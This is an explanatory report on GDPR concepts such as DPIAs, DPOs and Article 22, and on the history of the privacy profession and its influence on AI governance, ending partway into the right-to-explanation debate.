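# How the privacy and data protection profession shaped AI governance

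## Data protection law and its main tools

Data protection law governs how organisations may collect, use and share information about people. Its best-known example is the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, which has applied since May 2018. It also binds companies outside the Union that offer goods or services to people there or monitor their behaviour there. The GDPR grew out of laws that European countries passed when governments first computerised their files. The officers, lawyers, consultants and trainers who help organisations comply with such laws now form a profession. When organisations took up AI, many made these people responsible for it, and lawmakers who wrote rules for AI borrowed from their methods. Those methods are based on a few legal concepts and procedures.

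### Privacy and data protection

European law treats privacy and data protection as separate rights, although many people use the terms as synonyms. Privacy is a person's interest in keeping part of life free from intrusion. Article 7 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects it, covering private and family life, the home and communications. Article 8 covers data protection, which applies to information about people whether or not that information is private. If a neighbour looks through someone's bedroom window, that invades the person's privacy, but data protection law does not apply. An employer's list of names and desk numbers contains no secrets, but the employer still needs a lawful reason to keep it, must keep it accurate, and must give employees a copy of their own entries on request.

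Data protection law also addresses harms other than the exposure of secrets. In the recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, the European Union lists discrimination, identity theft, financial loss and damage to reputation among the harms that can result when organisations handle personal data.

### The basic concepts

Personal data are any information relating to an identified or identifiable living person, whom the law calls the data subject. The word "identifiable" makes the definition broad. It covers names, but also location trails, customer numbers and online identifiers, if someone could reasonably use them, alone or with other information, to single a person out. Records in which a code replaces the name are still personal data for anyone who can restore the name. The law does not cover truly anonymous information.

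The European Commission proposed narrowing this definition in November 2025, in a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. The member states agreed to keep the existing wording, according to White's October 2026 article for the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP), *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. The European Parliament had not yet settled its position, so the 2016 definition stands for now.

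"Processing" covers almost anything an organisation can do with personal data, including collecting, storing, combining, disclosing and deleting it. The controller is the organisation that decides why and how to process the data, and it is legally responsible for the processing. A processor handles data on a controller's behalf and has fewer duties. For example, if a private hospital has a software company predict, on the hospital's instructions, which patients will miss their appointments, the hospital is the controller and the company is a processor. If the company starts using the patient records to improve its own products, it becomes a controller for that use because it has chosen the purpose itself.

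Article 5 sets out the principles that every controller must follow. Purpose limitation requires a controller to collect data for specified, explicit and legitimate purposes and not to use them later in ways incompatible with those purposes. Data minimisation requires it to hold only data that are adequate, relevant and necessary for the purpose. The article also requires fairness and openness towards data subjects, accuracy, security, and limits on how long the controller keeps the data. Under the accountability principle, the controller must comply with all of these principles and be able to show that it does. Much of the privacy profession's paperwork exists to demonstrate this compliance.

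Every use of personal data also needs a legal basis. Article 6 provides six:

- the data subject has consented;
- the controller needs the data to perform a contract with the data subject, or to take steps at that person's request before making one;
- a legal obligation requires the processing;
- someone's life or other vital interests depend on it;
- the controller is carrying out a task in the public interest or exercising official authority;
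- the controller or a third party has a legitimate interest that the data subject's own interests and rights do not override.

Consent is the most familiar of these and among the hardest to get right. It must be "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous", and the person must express it by a statement or a clear affirmative act, so a pre-ticked box does not count. The controller must be able to prove that it obtained consent. People may withdraw consent at any time, and withdrawing it must be as easy as giving it. A controller that relies on legitimate interests does not need permission, but it must weigh its interest against the effects on the people concerned, who may object. Public authorities cannot use this basis for their official tasks. For sensitive data, such as data on health, ethnic origin, religion or political opinions, Article 9 requires a justification in addition to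 the legal basis.

Each country's data protection authority enforces these rules and can investigate, issue orders and impose fines. Fines for breaching the principles or data subjects' rights can reach €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The maximum is half that for failures in the procedures described below, such as not carrying out an impact assessment.

### The data protection impact assessment

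A data protection impact assessment (DPIA) is a written assessment that a controller makes before it begins a risky use of personal data. Article 35 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires one when a planned use of data, especially one that relies on new technology, would probably put people's rights and freedoms at high risk. It names three cases that always qualify. The first is the systematic and extensive evaluation of people by automated means, used to make decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects. The second is large-scale processing of sensitive data or criminal records. The third is large-scale, systematic monitoring of a publicly accessible area, for instance by cameras across a city centre. Each data protection authority must publish a list of other kinds of processing that need a DPIA, and may publish a list of kinds that do not.

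The hospital's prediction software would need one, since it draws on health records in bulk. Article 35(7) fixes the minimum contents, in this order:

1. a systematic description of the planned processing and its purposes, including the legitimate interest where the controller relies on one;
2. an assessment of whether the processing is necessary and proportionate to those purposes;
3. an assessment of the risks to the rights and freedoms of data subjects;
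4. the measures the controller plans to take against those risks, with safeguards, security and ways of demonstrating compliance.

For the hospital, the description would cover which records go into the software, who sees the predictions and what the booking clerks do with them. To show necessity, the hospital would have to explain why texting every patient would not be enough, and whether the software needs diagnoses as well as past attendance. The risks include a leak of records and, less obviously, that the software might give poor scores to patients from districts with bad bus services, whose slots the clerks then double-book. The hospital might respond by leaving out postcodes, limiting access to the scores and checking every few months which patients lose out.

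The controller carries out the assessment itself. It must seek the advice of its data protection officer, if it has one, and, "where appropriate", the views of the people affected or their representatives. A single DPIA can cover a set of similar operations with similar risks. The controller has no general duty to publish the assessment. Where necessary, and at least when the risk changes, it must review whether its practice still matches the assessment. For some processing that a statute requires or authorises, the controller usually need not repeat the work if lawmakers assessed the impact when they passed the statute.

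Most DPIAs stay inside the organisation, but under Article 36 the controller must consult the data protection authority before processing starts if the assessment shows a high risk that it cannot reduce by reasonable means. The controller sends the DPIA, the purposes and means of the processing, the planned safeguards, the division of responsibilities among the organisations involved and anything else the authority asks for. If the authority thinks the plan would break the law, it has up to eight weeks to give written advice, and it can add six more for a complex case. These periods can be suspended while the authority waits for information. The authority may also use its ordinary powers, including a ban on the processing. Prior consultation is not a licensing system, so the controller does not gain approval if the deadline passes without a reply, and the authority can still intervene later.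 National law may, however, require prior authorisation for tasks in the public interest.

### The data protection officer

A data protection officer (DPO) is an adviser and monitor within an organisation, with legal guarantees of independence. Article 37 requires every public authority to appoint one, except courts acting in their judicial capacity. It also requires one at any organisation whose core activities require regular and systematic monitoring of people on a large scale, or consist of large-scale processing of sensitive data or criminal records. Processing health records is part of a hospital's core activities because it cannot treat patients without them, whereas payroll is ancillary to an engineering firm's business. National law may extend the duty to other organisations.

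The DPO may be an employee or an outside contractor, and a group of companies can share one. The law asks for expert knowledge of data protection law and practice, without prescribing any degree or certificate. Article 39 gives the DPO these tasks at a minimum:

- to inform and advise the organisation and its staff about their duties;
- to monitor compliance, including training and audits;
- to advise on DPIAs when asked, and to monitor how the organisation carries them out;
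- to cooperate with the data protection authority and act as its contact point.

Article 38 requires the organisation to involve the DPO properly and in good time in all data protection matters, and to supply the resources and access the work requires. Nobody may instruct the DPO on how to perform the DPO's tasks, and the organisation may not dismiss or penalise the DPO for performing them. The DPO reports directly to the highest level of management, and data subjects can contact the DPO about their data.

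The DPO is independent but has limited power. The DPO advises and monitors, while the controller makes the decisions and is legally responsible for them. A DPO may hold other duties if they create no conflict of interests. For example, a head of marketing who decides what customer data to collect could not also serve as DPO, because they would be checking their own decisions.

### Records of processing

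Article 30 requires controllers to keep a written record of what they do with personal data. For each activity, the record gives the purpose, the categories of people and data, the categories of recipients, any transfers outside the EU and, where possible, the deadlines for deletion and a general description of the security measures. It also includes the contact details of the controller and its DPO. Processors keep a shorter version. The data protection authority can ask to see the record at any time. Privacy offices often begin their work with it, because an organisation can hardly assess processing it does not know about.

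Small organisations have an exemption, which the EU is widening. In the 2016 text it covers those with fewer than 250 employees, but it does not apply if the processing is more than occasional, involves sensitive data or is likely to pose a risk. A shop with ten staff and a monthly payroll must therefore record the payroll. The Commission first proposed raising the limit to 750 employees, according to *Targeted modifications of the GDPR*, a notice from the EDPB, the board of European data protection authorities. The compromise in the Council of the European Union's *Omnibus IV* (2026) set it at 1,000. Le Monde Informatique's *RGPD* (2026), a French trade press report of 26 November, announced that the Parliament had voted for that figure. The old wording applies until the twentieth day after the change is published in the EU's Official Journal.

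Under the new text, an organisation below the limit has to record only activities that are likely to pose a high risk under Article 35, or that form part of a core activity for which it must appoint a DPO. A private clinic with 600 staff would still have to record what it does with patient files but could probably stop recording its newsletter list. Public authorities must still keep full records. Roccia, in *A view from Brussels*, an opinion piece for the IAPP, expects many organisations to keep records anyway. They must still work out which of their processing is high-risk, and they use the records to keep track of it.

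### Decisions by machine

Article 22 is the closest the GDPR comes to a rule about AI, although the term does not appear in the regulation. It gives people a right to be free from any decision "based solely on automated processing", including profiling, if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Profiling means the automated use of personal data to evaluate someone, for example to predict their health, their performance at work or their ability to pay. The recitals give as examples the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without any human intervention.

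A controller may still take such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person has given explicit consent. If the controller relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. Tighter conditions apply to decisions that use sensitive data.

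The article's reach depends on each part of its wording. If a booking clerk at the hospital looks at the prediction and makes a real choice about the appointment, the decision is not "solely" automated. If the software cancels the appointment by itself, the article applies only if losing the appointment significantly affects the patient, which would probably differ between a routine check-up and a cancer scan. The Digital Omnibus would have reworked this article too, but the member states' first compromise text appeared to drop that change, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups.

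### The vocabulary of AI

The EU's AI Act of 2024 assigns duties by a different set of roles. A provider is an organisation that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer is an organisation that uses an AI system in its professional activity. Amendments of July 2026, covered in the law firm Cuatrecasas' notice *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), simplify how the Act applies. They are separate from the pending changes to the GDPR.

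These roles only partly overlap with those of data protection law. The hospital is the deployer of its prediction software and also the controller of the patient data. The software company is a provider under the AI Act but may be only a processor under the GDPR. A company that sells software for spotting cracks in turbine blades can be a provider without being a controller of any data the software examines. Certain deployers must also carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment, which is similar to a DPIA, before they use a high-risk system.

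"AI governance" has two meanings, and people who use one do not always know the other. In companies, it means the rules and roles that keep an organisation's AI lawful and reliable. Someone in charge of it might maintain a list of the AI systems in use, decide who must approve a new one, and check contracts with suppliers. The work resembles that of a privacy office, and the same people often do both.

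In AI safety, the field concerned with preventing serious harm from advanced AI, "AI governance" refers to how companies, states and international bodies steer that technology. Allan Dafoe, then at the University of Oxford's Centre for the Governance of AI, gave an early statement of this meaning in *AI Governance* (2018), describing a field that studies "how humanity can best navigate the transition to advanced AI systems". In Dafoe's account, AI safety deals with the technical question of how to build AI, and AI governance with the institutions and contexts in which people build and use it. Dafoe asks readers to imagine a leading laboratory that believes a big push could give it superhuman abilities in areas such as cyber-operations or persuasion within 6 to 24 months. Dafoe calls preparing for such a moment, and for the other high-stakes consequences of advanced AI, the AI governance problem.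 The dangers Dafoe lists are robust totalitarianism, war between great powers, superhuman systems not fully aligned with human values, and competition that gradually erodes what people care about. Dafoe focused on extreme risks but added that this did not necessarily imply they were probable.

Later definitions leave more room for the company meaning. *AI Strategy, Policy, and Governance* (Dafoe, 2019), a set of slides, defines governance descriptively as the processes by which people make and implement decisions, including norms, policies, institutions and laws. *AI Governance* (Dafoe, 2022), a handbook chapter, applies the term to the norms and institutions that shape how AI is built and deployed, and to the policy and research efforts to make it go well. That description would cover both a hospital's approval procedure for new software and a treaty between nuclear powers on military AI,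 although the two differ enormously in the size of the danger and in who has the power to prevent it.

Other terms come mainly from AI safety. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable built so far. Capability risk is the danger from what a model can do, such as attack computer networks, regardless of the data its developers used to train it. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps, choosing its own actions and using tools such as a browser or an email account.

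Data protection impact assessments, data protection officers and processing records are all designed for organisations that use information about people. AI governance, in both senses, has to cover that use as well as frontier models and agents. Which parts of AI governance came from data protection, and do they suit the risks?

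## How privacy became a corporate profession, 1970 to 2018

*Why data protection legislation offers a powerful tool for regulating AI*, published by the Future of Privacy Forum, a Washington think tank, claims that lawmakers created data protection law in the 1960s and 1970s in response to automation, computers and the idea of future "thinking machines". On that account, current AI rules are something like the next generation of the same law. Documents from the period support the claim about computers, although there was only debate in the 1960s and the first statute dates from 1970. The claim about thinking machines holds mainly for France and, through French influence, for one article of EU law.

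### Rules for computers

The most influential American text of the period is *Records, Computers and the Rights of Citizens* (1973), which an outside committee wrote for the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare (HEW). Willis Ware, a computer specialist at the RAND Corporation, led the committee. Its members included state legislators, a hospital director, a union official and Joseph Weizenbaum, the computer scientist who wrote ELIZA, a 1960s program that imitated a psychotherapist. Most members felt no urgency at first. After hearing more than 100 witnesses, they concluded that record systems could now affect people much more easily than people could affect the systems.

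Their remedy was a code of "fair information practice" with five principles:

- no organisation may keep a system of personal records whose existence is secret;
- people must be able to find out what is on record about them and how the organisation uses it;
- people must be able to stop information obtained for one purpose from serving another without their consent;
- people must be able to correct or amend their records;
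- the organisation must make sure that the data are reliable for their intended use, and must take precautions against misuse.

The committee turned these principles into working rules that covered much of what privacy officers would later do. Every organisation had to name "one person immediately responsible for the system", teach its staff the rules, log each use of the data and specify penalties for anyone who punished a whistleblower. It also had to publish a description of the system every year and, before starting or enlarging one, give notice early enough for the people affected to comment.

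The committee wanted this code to cover companies as well as government, with criminal penalties and a right to sue. In the Privacy Act of 1974, Congress adopted the principles but applied them only to federal agencies. The archived *History of the Privacy Act of 1974* counts the report among the more significant influences on that law. American companies were subject to privacy rules for particular industries, but not to a general privacy statute.

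Computers were only one cause of the first privacy laws. *Futuring digital privacy* calls government computing "an important factor" behind them, a more careful claim than the think tank's. *Putting People Power into US Privacy Law* (2025) places California's constitutional right to privacy, from the early 1970s, in the context of the social movements of the time as well as the rise of computers. The HEW committee worried most about the spread of the Social Security number and the dossiers that somebody might assemble with it. Its code required accurate data for any decision about a person's character or benefits, but did not forbid leaving that decision to a machine.

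The earliest European data protection laws also dealt with computers that stored and sorted records. *The Emergence of Personal Data Protection as a Fundamental Right* (González Fuster, 2014) begins with the German state of Hesse, whose act of 1970 introduced the term *Datenschutz*, or data protection, and with Sweden's Data Act of 1973. The Hesse act applied only to automated files, and the Swedish act required a permit from a public board before anyone put personal records into machine-readable form.

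### The French rule on machine judgement

France went further because of a scandal. In 1974 the press revealed SAFARI, a government plan to link the state's files on every citizen through a single identifying number. According to *The Normative Potential of the European Rule on Automated Decisions* (Djeffal, 2020), the government's 1976 bill would have prohibited fully automated decisions by courts and public administrations. Parliament extended the ban to private organisations, and in January 1978 the ban became section 2 of the French data protection act.

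The section was stricter for courts than for everyone else. When judging someone's conduct, a court could not base any decision on automatic processing that described the person's profile or personality, even if the software only advised the judge. Everyone else, public or private, could use such processing but could not base a decision on it alone. Section 3 gave people the right to know and dispute "the data and logic" behind automated results used against them.

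The parliamentary report behind the act is the best evidence for what the think tank said about thinking machines, and it is surprisingly similar to a modern report. The legislators had heard of "crime coefficients" in the United States. They feared that decisions would lose their humane character, though they admitted that human decisions were fallible too, and they warned of a "flight from responsibility in the face of the computer". Djeffal points out that they were describing a distant scenario, not any system then in use.

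The act also required organisations to obtain permission before building databases about people, but the French police did not always comply. In *Automating Society 2019*, Kayser-Bril (2019) cites a 2011 parliamentary review which found that more than a quarter of police databases had never had legal authorisation, and the state then legalised them.

For years the French rule had few imitators. In 1980 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a club of mostly rich countries, adopted non-binding guidelines that restated the fair information practices as eight principles for international use. One of the eight was new and later mattered greatly. It was that a data controller should be accountable for complying with the others. In 1981 the Council of Europe, the human rights organisation in Strasbourg, opened for signature Convention 108, the first binding treaty on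 data protection. The convention contained nothing on automated decisions until governments agreed a revised version in 2018.

Article 15 of the EU's 1995 Data Protection Directive, the law that the GDPR replaced, extended the French rule to the EU. *Minding the machine* (Bygrave, 2000) prints the texts side by side, and the wording is visibly borrowed. The French act covers decisions "involving an appraisal of human conduct" and processing that describes a "profile or personality", while the Commission's 1990 proposal covers decisions "involving an assessment of his conduct" and data that define "his profile or personality". The member states argued over whether to have such a rule, according to Djeffal, and the final version had exceptions that the French original lacked.

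The Commission gave two reasons for the article. First, people would have no chance to influence decisions if powerful institutions judged them by their "data shadow". Second, a computer's output looks so objective that an official may give it too much weight and abdicate responsibility. In 1992 the Commission explained how the article would apply to a bank. The bank could let a scoring program approve loans, but if the score was bad, it might have to delay its answer until somebody had made a "flesh and blood" study of the case.

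Clifford, Goldenfein and colleagues, in *A Right of Social Dialogue on Automated Decision-Making*, propose that Article 15 descends instead from the German works councils of the 1920s and the later European rights of workers to information and consultation. Article 15's first example is performance at work, which fits their account. But they show only a resemblance, while the drafts support a French origin.

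Article 15 set much the same conditions as Article 22 of the GDPR does now, but it also required the automated processing to evaluate something about the person's character, such as creditworthiness or reliability. A program that refused credit after analysing someone's payment history met this condition, but a cash machine that refused money because the account was empty did not. Bygrave compared the right to a house of cards, because it did not apply unless every condition was met. The exceptions weakened it further. For example, an employer could apparently select successful applicants by a computerised personality test alone, because they had got the contract they asked for.

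*Humans in the GDPR and AIA Governance of Automated and Algorithmic Systems* (Lazcoz and de Hert, 2022) describes Article 15 of the 1995 Data Protection Directive as rarely enforced and easily circumvented. Few companies had much reason to employ anyone to handle compliance with it until machine learning spread and its successor, Article 22 of the GDPR, became the subject of a large dispute.

American companies faced even weaker rules on automated decisions than European ones. In 2000 the EU and the United States agreed the "safe harbor" terms on which American firms could receive personal data from Europe. Bygrave noted that these terms omitted the principle of Article 15, the EU provision restricting fully automated decisions about people. Privacy was just then becoming a corporate career in the United States. The people who took it up learned to manage notices, customer files and consent,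 but had no general rule on automated decisions to apply.

### The first privacy officers

West Germany had made a version of HEW's "one person" compulsory in 1977. Its Federal Data Protection Act required a company to appoint a data protection officer if it regularly had at least five employees handling personal data by computer. The officer inspected the company from inside, which saved the state some work. Under the 1995 Directive, companies normally had to notify the authority of their automated processing, but other member states could copy the German model and excuse companies that appointed an independent officer. France did so in 2004.

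US companies began appointing privacy officers although the country had no general privacy law. Acxiom, a consumer data broker, put Jennifer Barrett in charge of privacy in 1991. AllAdvantage, which paid people to look at advertisements as they browsed, made Ray Everett-Church its chief privacy officer in 1999, and IBM gave Harriet Pearson the same title in 2000. The advertising company DoubleClick created its post during a crisis. It had bought a firm with records of millions of households' catalogue purchases and planned to link the names in those records to people's browsing. After a public outcry and an inquiry by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, DoubleClick dropped the plan and hired Jules Polonetsky, New York City's consumer affairs commissioner, to run privacy. Polonetsky later led the Future of Privacy Forum, the source of the claim about thinking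 machines and an institution that the privacy profession produced.

Law soon gave companies more reasons to hire privacy staff. Federal health privacy rules, published in 2000, required hospitals and insurers to designate a privacy official. Banks had to send customers privacy notices. The FTC treated a broken privacy promise as a deceptive practice, so someone at the company had to know what it had promised. From 2003, California required businesses to tell people when their data leaked, and other states followed, so failures that companies used to keep quiet became public.

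A group of officers founded what is now the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP) in 2000. It had about 500 members in 2002, over 6,500 in 2010 and more than 45,000 in 2018. These figures are a rough guide to the size of the profession, since they include lawyers, consultants and software sellers and leave out officers who never joined. Even so, the association had grown ninetyfold in sixteen years. It ran conferences where officers compared methods, and in 2004 it began to examine candidates for a certificate, the Certified Information Privacy Professional. Employers could then advertise for a qualification that no law had defined. (The association would later do the same for AI governance.)

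The IAPP's last jump in membership coincided with the GDPR. The Commission's 2012 proposal would have required a DPO at every company with 250 or more employees. The final text dropped the size test, so small firms can need one too. In 2016 the IAPP estimated that the regulation would create a need for at least 75,000 DPOs worldwide. The IAPP sells training to DPOs, so it had an interest in a high estimate, but it was right that demand would grow. The GDPR extended a German office across Europe, and the IAPP, a largely American association, was ready to train the people who would fill it.

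### Where impact assessments came from

The privacy impact assessment, the privacy officer's best-known document, has its origin in environmental law. The US National Environmental Policy Act, which took effect in January 1970, required federal agencies to write a detailed statement of the environmental effects of any major project, and of the alternatives, before going ahead. Agencies published drafts, the public commented, and opponents could sue over an inadequate statement. The act did not require an agency to choose the least harmful option, and the Supreme Court confirmed in 1989 that it allowed an agency to proceed with a damaging project after properly studying the damage.

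Three years after the environmental act, HEW's committee proposed a similar requirement for advance notice. An organisation planning a new data system would have had to announce its purposes, the categories of people and data, all the intended uses and the procedure for contesting a record, and then wait for comments. These steps make up a good part of a modern privacy assessment, although the committee did not ask for an analysis of risks.

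In a 2009 history of privacy impact assessments, the Australian consultant Roger Clarke traces them to environmental impact statements and to technology assessment, the 1970s practice of studying a technology's social effects for legislators. The term became common in the 1990s among officials in New Zealand, Canada and Australia. Clarke says that an assessment, unlike a compliance check, happens while the project can still change and considers what the public will tolerate as well as what the law allows.

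Governments then wrote privacy impact assessments into their procedures. Canada made them mandatory for federal institutions in 2002. That year the US E-Government Act required federal agencies to carry out an assessment before they bought or built technology that handles identifiable information, and to publish it where practicable. Britain's data protection authority published Europe's first handbook on the assessments in 2007.

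The GDPR's data protection impact assessment (DPIA) also derives from the permit systems of the 1970s. The 1995 Directive had kept a general duty to notify the authorities of automated processing, and "prior checking" for risky cases. In 2016 the EU replaced general notification with the DPIA and prior consultation, explaining in the GDPR's recitals that notification had caused expense without always improving protection.

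The public mostly lost its role as impact assessment moved from environmental policy to data protection. Neighbours of a planned dam could read and attack its environmental impact statement, but the public does not normally see a company's data protection impact assessment (DPIA). This suited businesses, which had trade secrets to protect, and it made the privacy officer more important, because the officer might be the only person involved who spoke for the data subjects.

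### Accountability as a management programme

The OECD guidelines had contained the word "accountability" since 1980, but for almost thirty years hardly anyone spelled out what a company should do to be accountable. The Centre for Information Policy Leadership supplied an answer. An American law firm, Hunton & Williams, had set up this centre in 2001, and member companies paid for it. In 2009, in what became known as the Galway project, it brought together regulators, businesses and academics with the support of the Irish data protection commissioner. The group agreed on five essential elements:

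- a commitment by the organisation, and internal policies that match outside standards such as laws;
- the means to put the policies into effect, including tools and training;
- internal oversight, with outside verification;
- openness towards individuals, and ways for them to take part;
- remedies when something goes wrong, and enforcement from outside.

Under the proposal, a company that could show it managed its risks would have more freedom in how it did so, above all when it sent data across borders. Regulators liked the requirement that companies demonstrate their risk management. Privacy commissioners in Canada published guidance in 2012 on building a "privacy management program", and the OECD put such programmes into its revised guidelines the next year. The GDPR made demonstrating compliance a legal duty, enforced by fines, but gave companies less freedom than they had hoped for.

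Nymity, a research company in Toronto, turned the idea into a framework of more than 130 privacy activities. The activities fell into 13 categories, including keeping an inventory of personal data, training staff, managing suppliers and handling breaches. A company chose activities from the framework, named an owner for each and kept a document as evidence. When the GDPR arrived, Nymity found 39 articles that required evidence that an organisation had taken some measure, and matched them to 55 of the framework's activities.

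The catalogue was useful to a privacy office with three staff and a sceptical finance director because it turned abstract principles into a work plan, and the office could report what share of the plan it had completed. At the hospital from the previous section, which used software to predict missed appointments, the catalogue would record that the booking clerks had attended privacy training and that someone had signed the DPIA. But the hospital could complete its programme on paper without measuring outcomes, such as whether patients from districts with bad buses still lost their slots.

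Early data rights were well suited to administration by a corporate office. *Data Rights in Transition* (Bosua, Clifford and colleagues, 2025) describes them as pragmatic, focused on fair processing, and less symbolically powerful than older human rights. An organisation can assign a rule about correcting records to an office that follows a procedure, but it would have more trouble doing that with human dignity, which *The right to a human in the loop* (Jones, 2017) studies as a theme in the law on automated decisions.

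### What privacy officers told researchers

American firms were spending heavily on privacy officers, training and certification, even though the country had only a patchwork of narrow laws and no dedicated privacy authority. *Privacy in Europe* (Bamberger and Mulligan, 2013) argued that this spending could not be explained by comparing statutes, the method scholars had long used to rate Europe's privacy regimes strong and the United States' weak. Almost no one had studied how companies handled privacy internally. The main exception was a 1994 book by H. Jeff Smith on seven American companies, which found that executives neglected privacy until an outside threat forced them to react.

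Bamberger and Mulligan, both at the University of California, Berkeley, used questionnaires and interviews with corporate privacy officers, regulators and others in the field. They began with nine chief privacy officers in the United States whom other experts had identified as leaders. They then studied Germany, Spain, France and the United Kingdom, reasoning that they could usefully compare European countries that shared one directive but applied it differently. Their book *Privacy on the Ground* (2015) covers all five countries.

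They found the strongest practices in Germany and the United States, two countries with very different laws. In both, the leading officers had access to senior management, took part in strategic decisions and had privacy staff in the business units. American officers talked about consumers' trust and expectations, and about managing risk. German officers placed data protection within a wider ethical framework and dealt with works councils. In Spain and France, privacy work more often meant complying with detailed rules by registering databases, filing forms and passing inspections. Spanish officers in particular tended to be isolated from the rest of the firm. British practice was somewhere in between.

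An American company could not look up what the FTC would consider unfair next year, so it needed someone who followed the agency's cases, talked to advocates, heard at conferences what other companies were doing, and could tell product managers that a plan would cause trouble. A junior lawyer with a checklist could have handled a detailed rule. Bamberger and Mulligan therefore gave more credit to the professionals, and to the regulators whose open-ended demands had made them necessary, than to the text of any statute. Germany complicates this argument a little, since its officers owed their position and independence to a statute.

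An earlier comparison by the same two scholars, published in 2008, suggests the same conclusion. The E-Government Act required both the State Department and the Department of Homeland Security to assess privacy before they used radio chips in travel documents. The State Department's assessment for the new passport was perfunctory, and the department strengthened the design only after receiving more than 2,000 public comments, most of them hostile. Homeland Security, which had a privacy office with experienced staff and some standing, did a much more thorough assessment. Because both agencies were subject to the same statute, the staff seem to have made the difference. Two agencies are a small sample, but they differ in fewer other ways than whole countries do.

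The interviews are good evidence of how respected privacy officers understood their work and where they sat in the company. They are weaker evidence on everything else, because leaders are not typical and people describe their own jobs kindly. The IAPP, whose members were the subject, also helped with the European research, and money from Intel and a Nokia grant supported the project alongside public funds. Bamberger and Mulligan called their first European conclusions tentative. Because the study relied mostly on privacy officers' accounts of their own influence, it can't settle whether engineers ever changed a product because of them.

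### Symbolic compliance

For *Designing Without Privacy* (2018), the American law professor Ari Waldman interviewed technologists, lawyers and privacy staff at technology companies, with Bamberger and Mulligan's findings in mind. Waldman found that the chief privacy officers' broad talk of trust had mostly not reached the engineers. Many engineers took privacy to mean giving users a notice, or equated it with security and encryption, and some had hardly dealt with the privacy team. Designers working to a deadline settled questions about data collection themselves, and the lawyers looked at the product late.

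In *Industry Unbound* (2021), based on interviews with scores of employees and on internal documents, Waldman argues that distance between offices was only part of the problem. In his account, companies also narrowed the privacy staff's job until it no longer threatened data collection. Many of those staff sincerely believed they were protecting people while they filled in assessments for products nobody intended to change.

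Waldman's evidence is also limited, because he depended on people who agreed to talk, often anonymously, and unhappy employees may talk more readily. Fieldwork of this kind can prove that some companies have both a well-staffed privacy office and an indifferent design team, but not how many do. It also doesn't refute the earlier interviews, since a privacy officer can have influence with the chief executive without influencing the people who write the code.

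Waldman's theory comes from Lauren Edelman, a sociologist of law who studied employment discrimination. The US Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbade discrimination without saying exactly what an employer had to do. Personnel managers and lawyers filled the gap with anti-discrimination policies, grievance procedures and training. These spread from firm to firm as the mark of a responsible employer, whether or not they reduced discrimination. Edelman and colleagues examined more than a thousand federal court decisions from 1965 to 1999 and found that judges increasingly treated the existence of such procedures as evidence of fair treatment, often without asking whether they worked. Through this symbolic compliance, as Edelman called it, the firms that the law was supposed to govern came to define what obeying it meant.

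Bamberger and Mulligan cite Edelman in *Privacy in Europe* and write of the promise of privacy's "managerialization", Edelman's word for managers translating law into business terms. So they and Waldman agree that when a law is vague, professionals decide what it means in practice. But Bamberger and Mulligan saw these professionals as experts with room to raise standards, while Waldman saw them as employees whose salaries depended on not raising standards too far.

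Edelman's evidence on how courts change over decades is the strongest of the three, but it comes from a different field. Few privacy programmes had been before a judge by 2018, so applying the theory to them relies on analogy. At least one case fits it uncomfortably well. Under a 2012 settlement with the FTC, Facebook had to run a comprehensive privacy programme and have outside assessors report on it every two years. PricewaterhouseCoopers assessed the period from February 2015 to February 2017 and found the controls effective enough to give reasonable assurance. During that period, Facebook learned that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on tens of millions of its users. The assessors had examined Facebook's procedures, largely against standards that Facebook had helped to set.

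The FTC grew dissatisfied with the paperwork, reopened the matter in 2018, and fined Facebook $5 billion the following year. Part of its remedy was to require more compliance work of the same kind, with a stronger privacy programme, more documented reviews, and designated compliance officers who had to certify regularly that the programme was working.

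## From a right to explanation to algorithmic impact assessments, 2016 to 2023

Lawyers paid little attention to Europe's rule on automated decisions for twenty years, and in 2016 the EU carried it over into the GDPR with small changes. By then banks, employers and advertisers were using machine learning, in which a program derives statistical rules from past cases. Even the program's developers may not know why it rejected a particular applicant. Until 2025, when the EU's highest court settled most of the question, scholars argued over whether the GDPR entitled that applicant to an explanation. Long before the ruling, several of them had decided that explanations were a weak remedy whether or not the law required them, and had turned to impact assessments, which privacy offices already used.

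### The dispute over a right to explanation

The claim that the GDPR would create a right to explanation came from *European Union regulations on algorithmic decision-making and a "right to explanation"* (Goodman and Flaxman, 2016), a short paper for computer scientists. The two Oxford researchers predicted that the regulation would "effectively create" a right to ask for an explanation of an algorithmic decision about oneself. They combined Article 22, which requires safeguards for people subject to automated decisions and names human intervention only as a minimum, with Articles 13 and 14, which require a controller that makes such decisions to give people "meaningful information about the logic involved". They argued that a model can be explained only if a human can understand it, and that an adequate explanation would at least relate the inputs to the prediction. People could then find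 out which features counted most, or whether the model was less likely to recommend a loan to a member of a minority.

Goodman and Flaxman cared about explanation partly because they doubted that a lender could prevent discrimination by deleting sensitive data. A postcode can stand in for race, and a lender that deletes everything correlated with race may have little left to predict with. To show a further difficulty, they simulated populations of 500 borrowers, each with a 95% chance of repaying, whatever their race. The lender approved a loan only if the lower end of its 95% confidence interval for the borrower's chance of repaying was above 90%. It approved every white borrower, but when non-white people made up less than 30% of the population, it refused them all because it had fewer examples of them, which made its estimates less certain.

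Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi began *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist* (2017) by distinguishing two kinds of explanation. A credit agency can explain how its system works in general, including the data it considers and how lenders use the scores, or it can explain one person's score, including the data used and the weight of each item. It can give the general explanation at any time, but it can explain a particular decision only after making it. Press reports had described a right to the second kind, and Wachter and colleagues looked for that right in three parts of the regulation.

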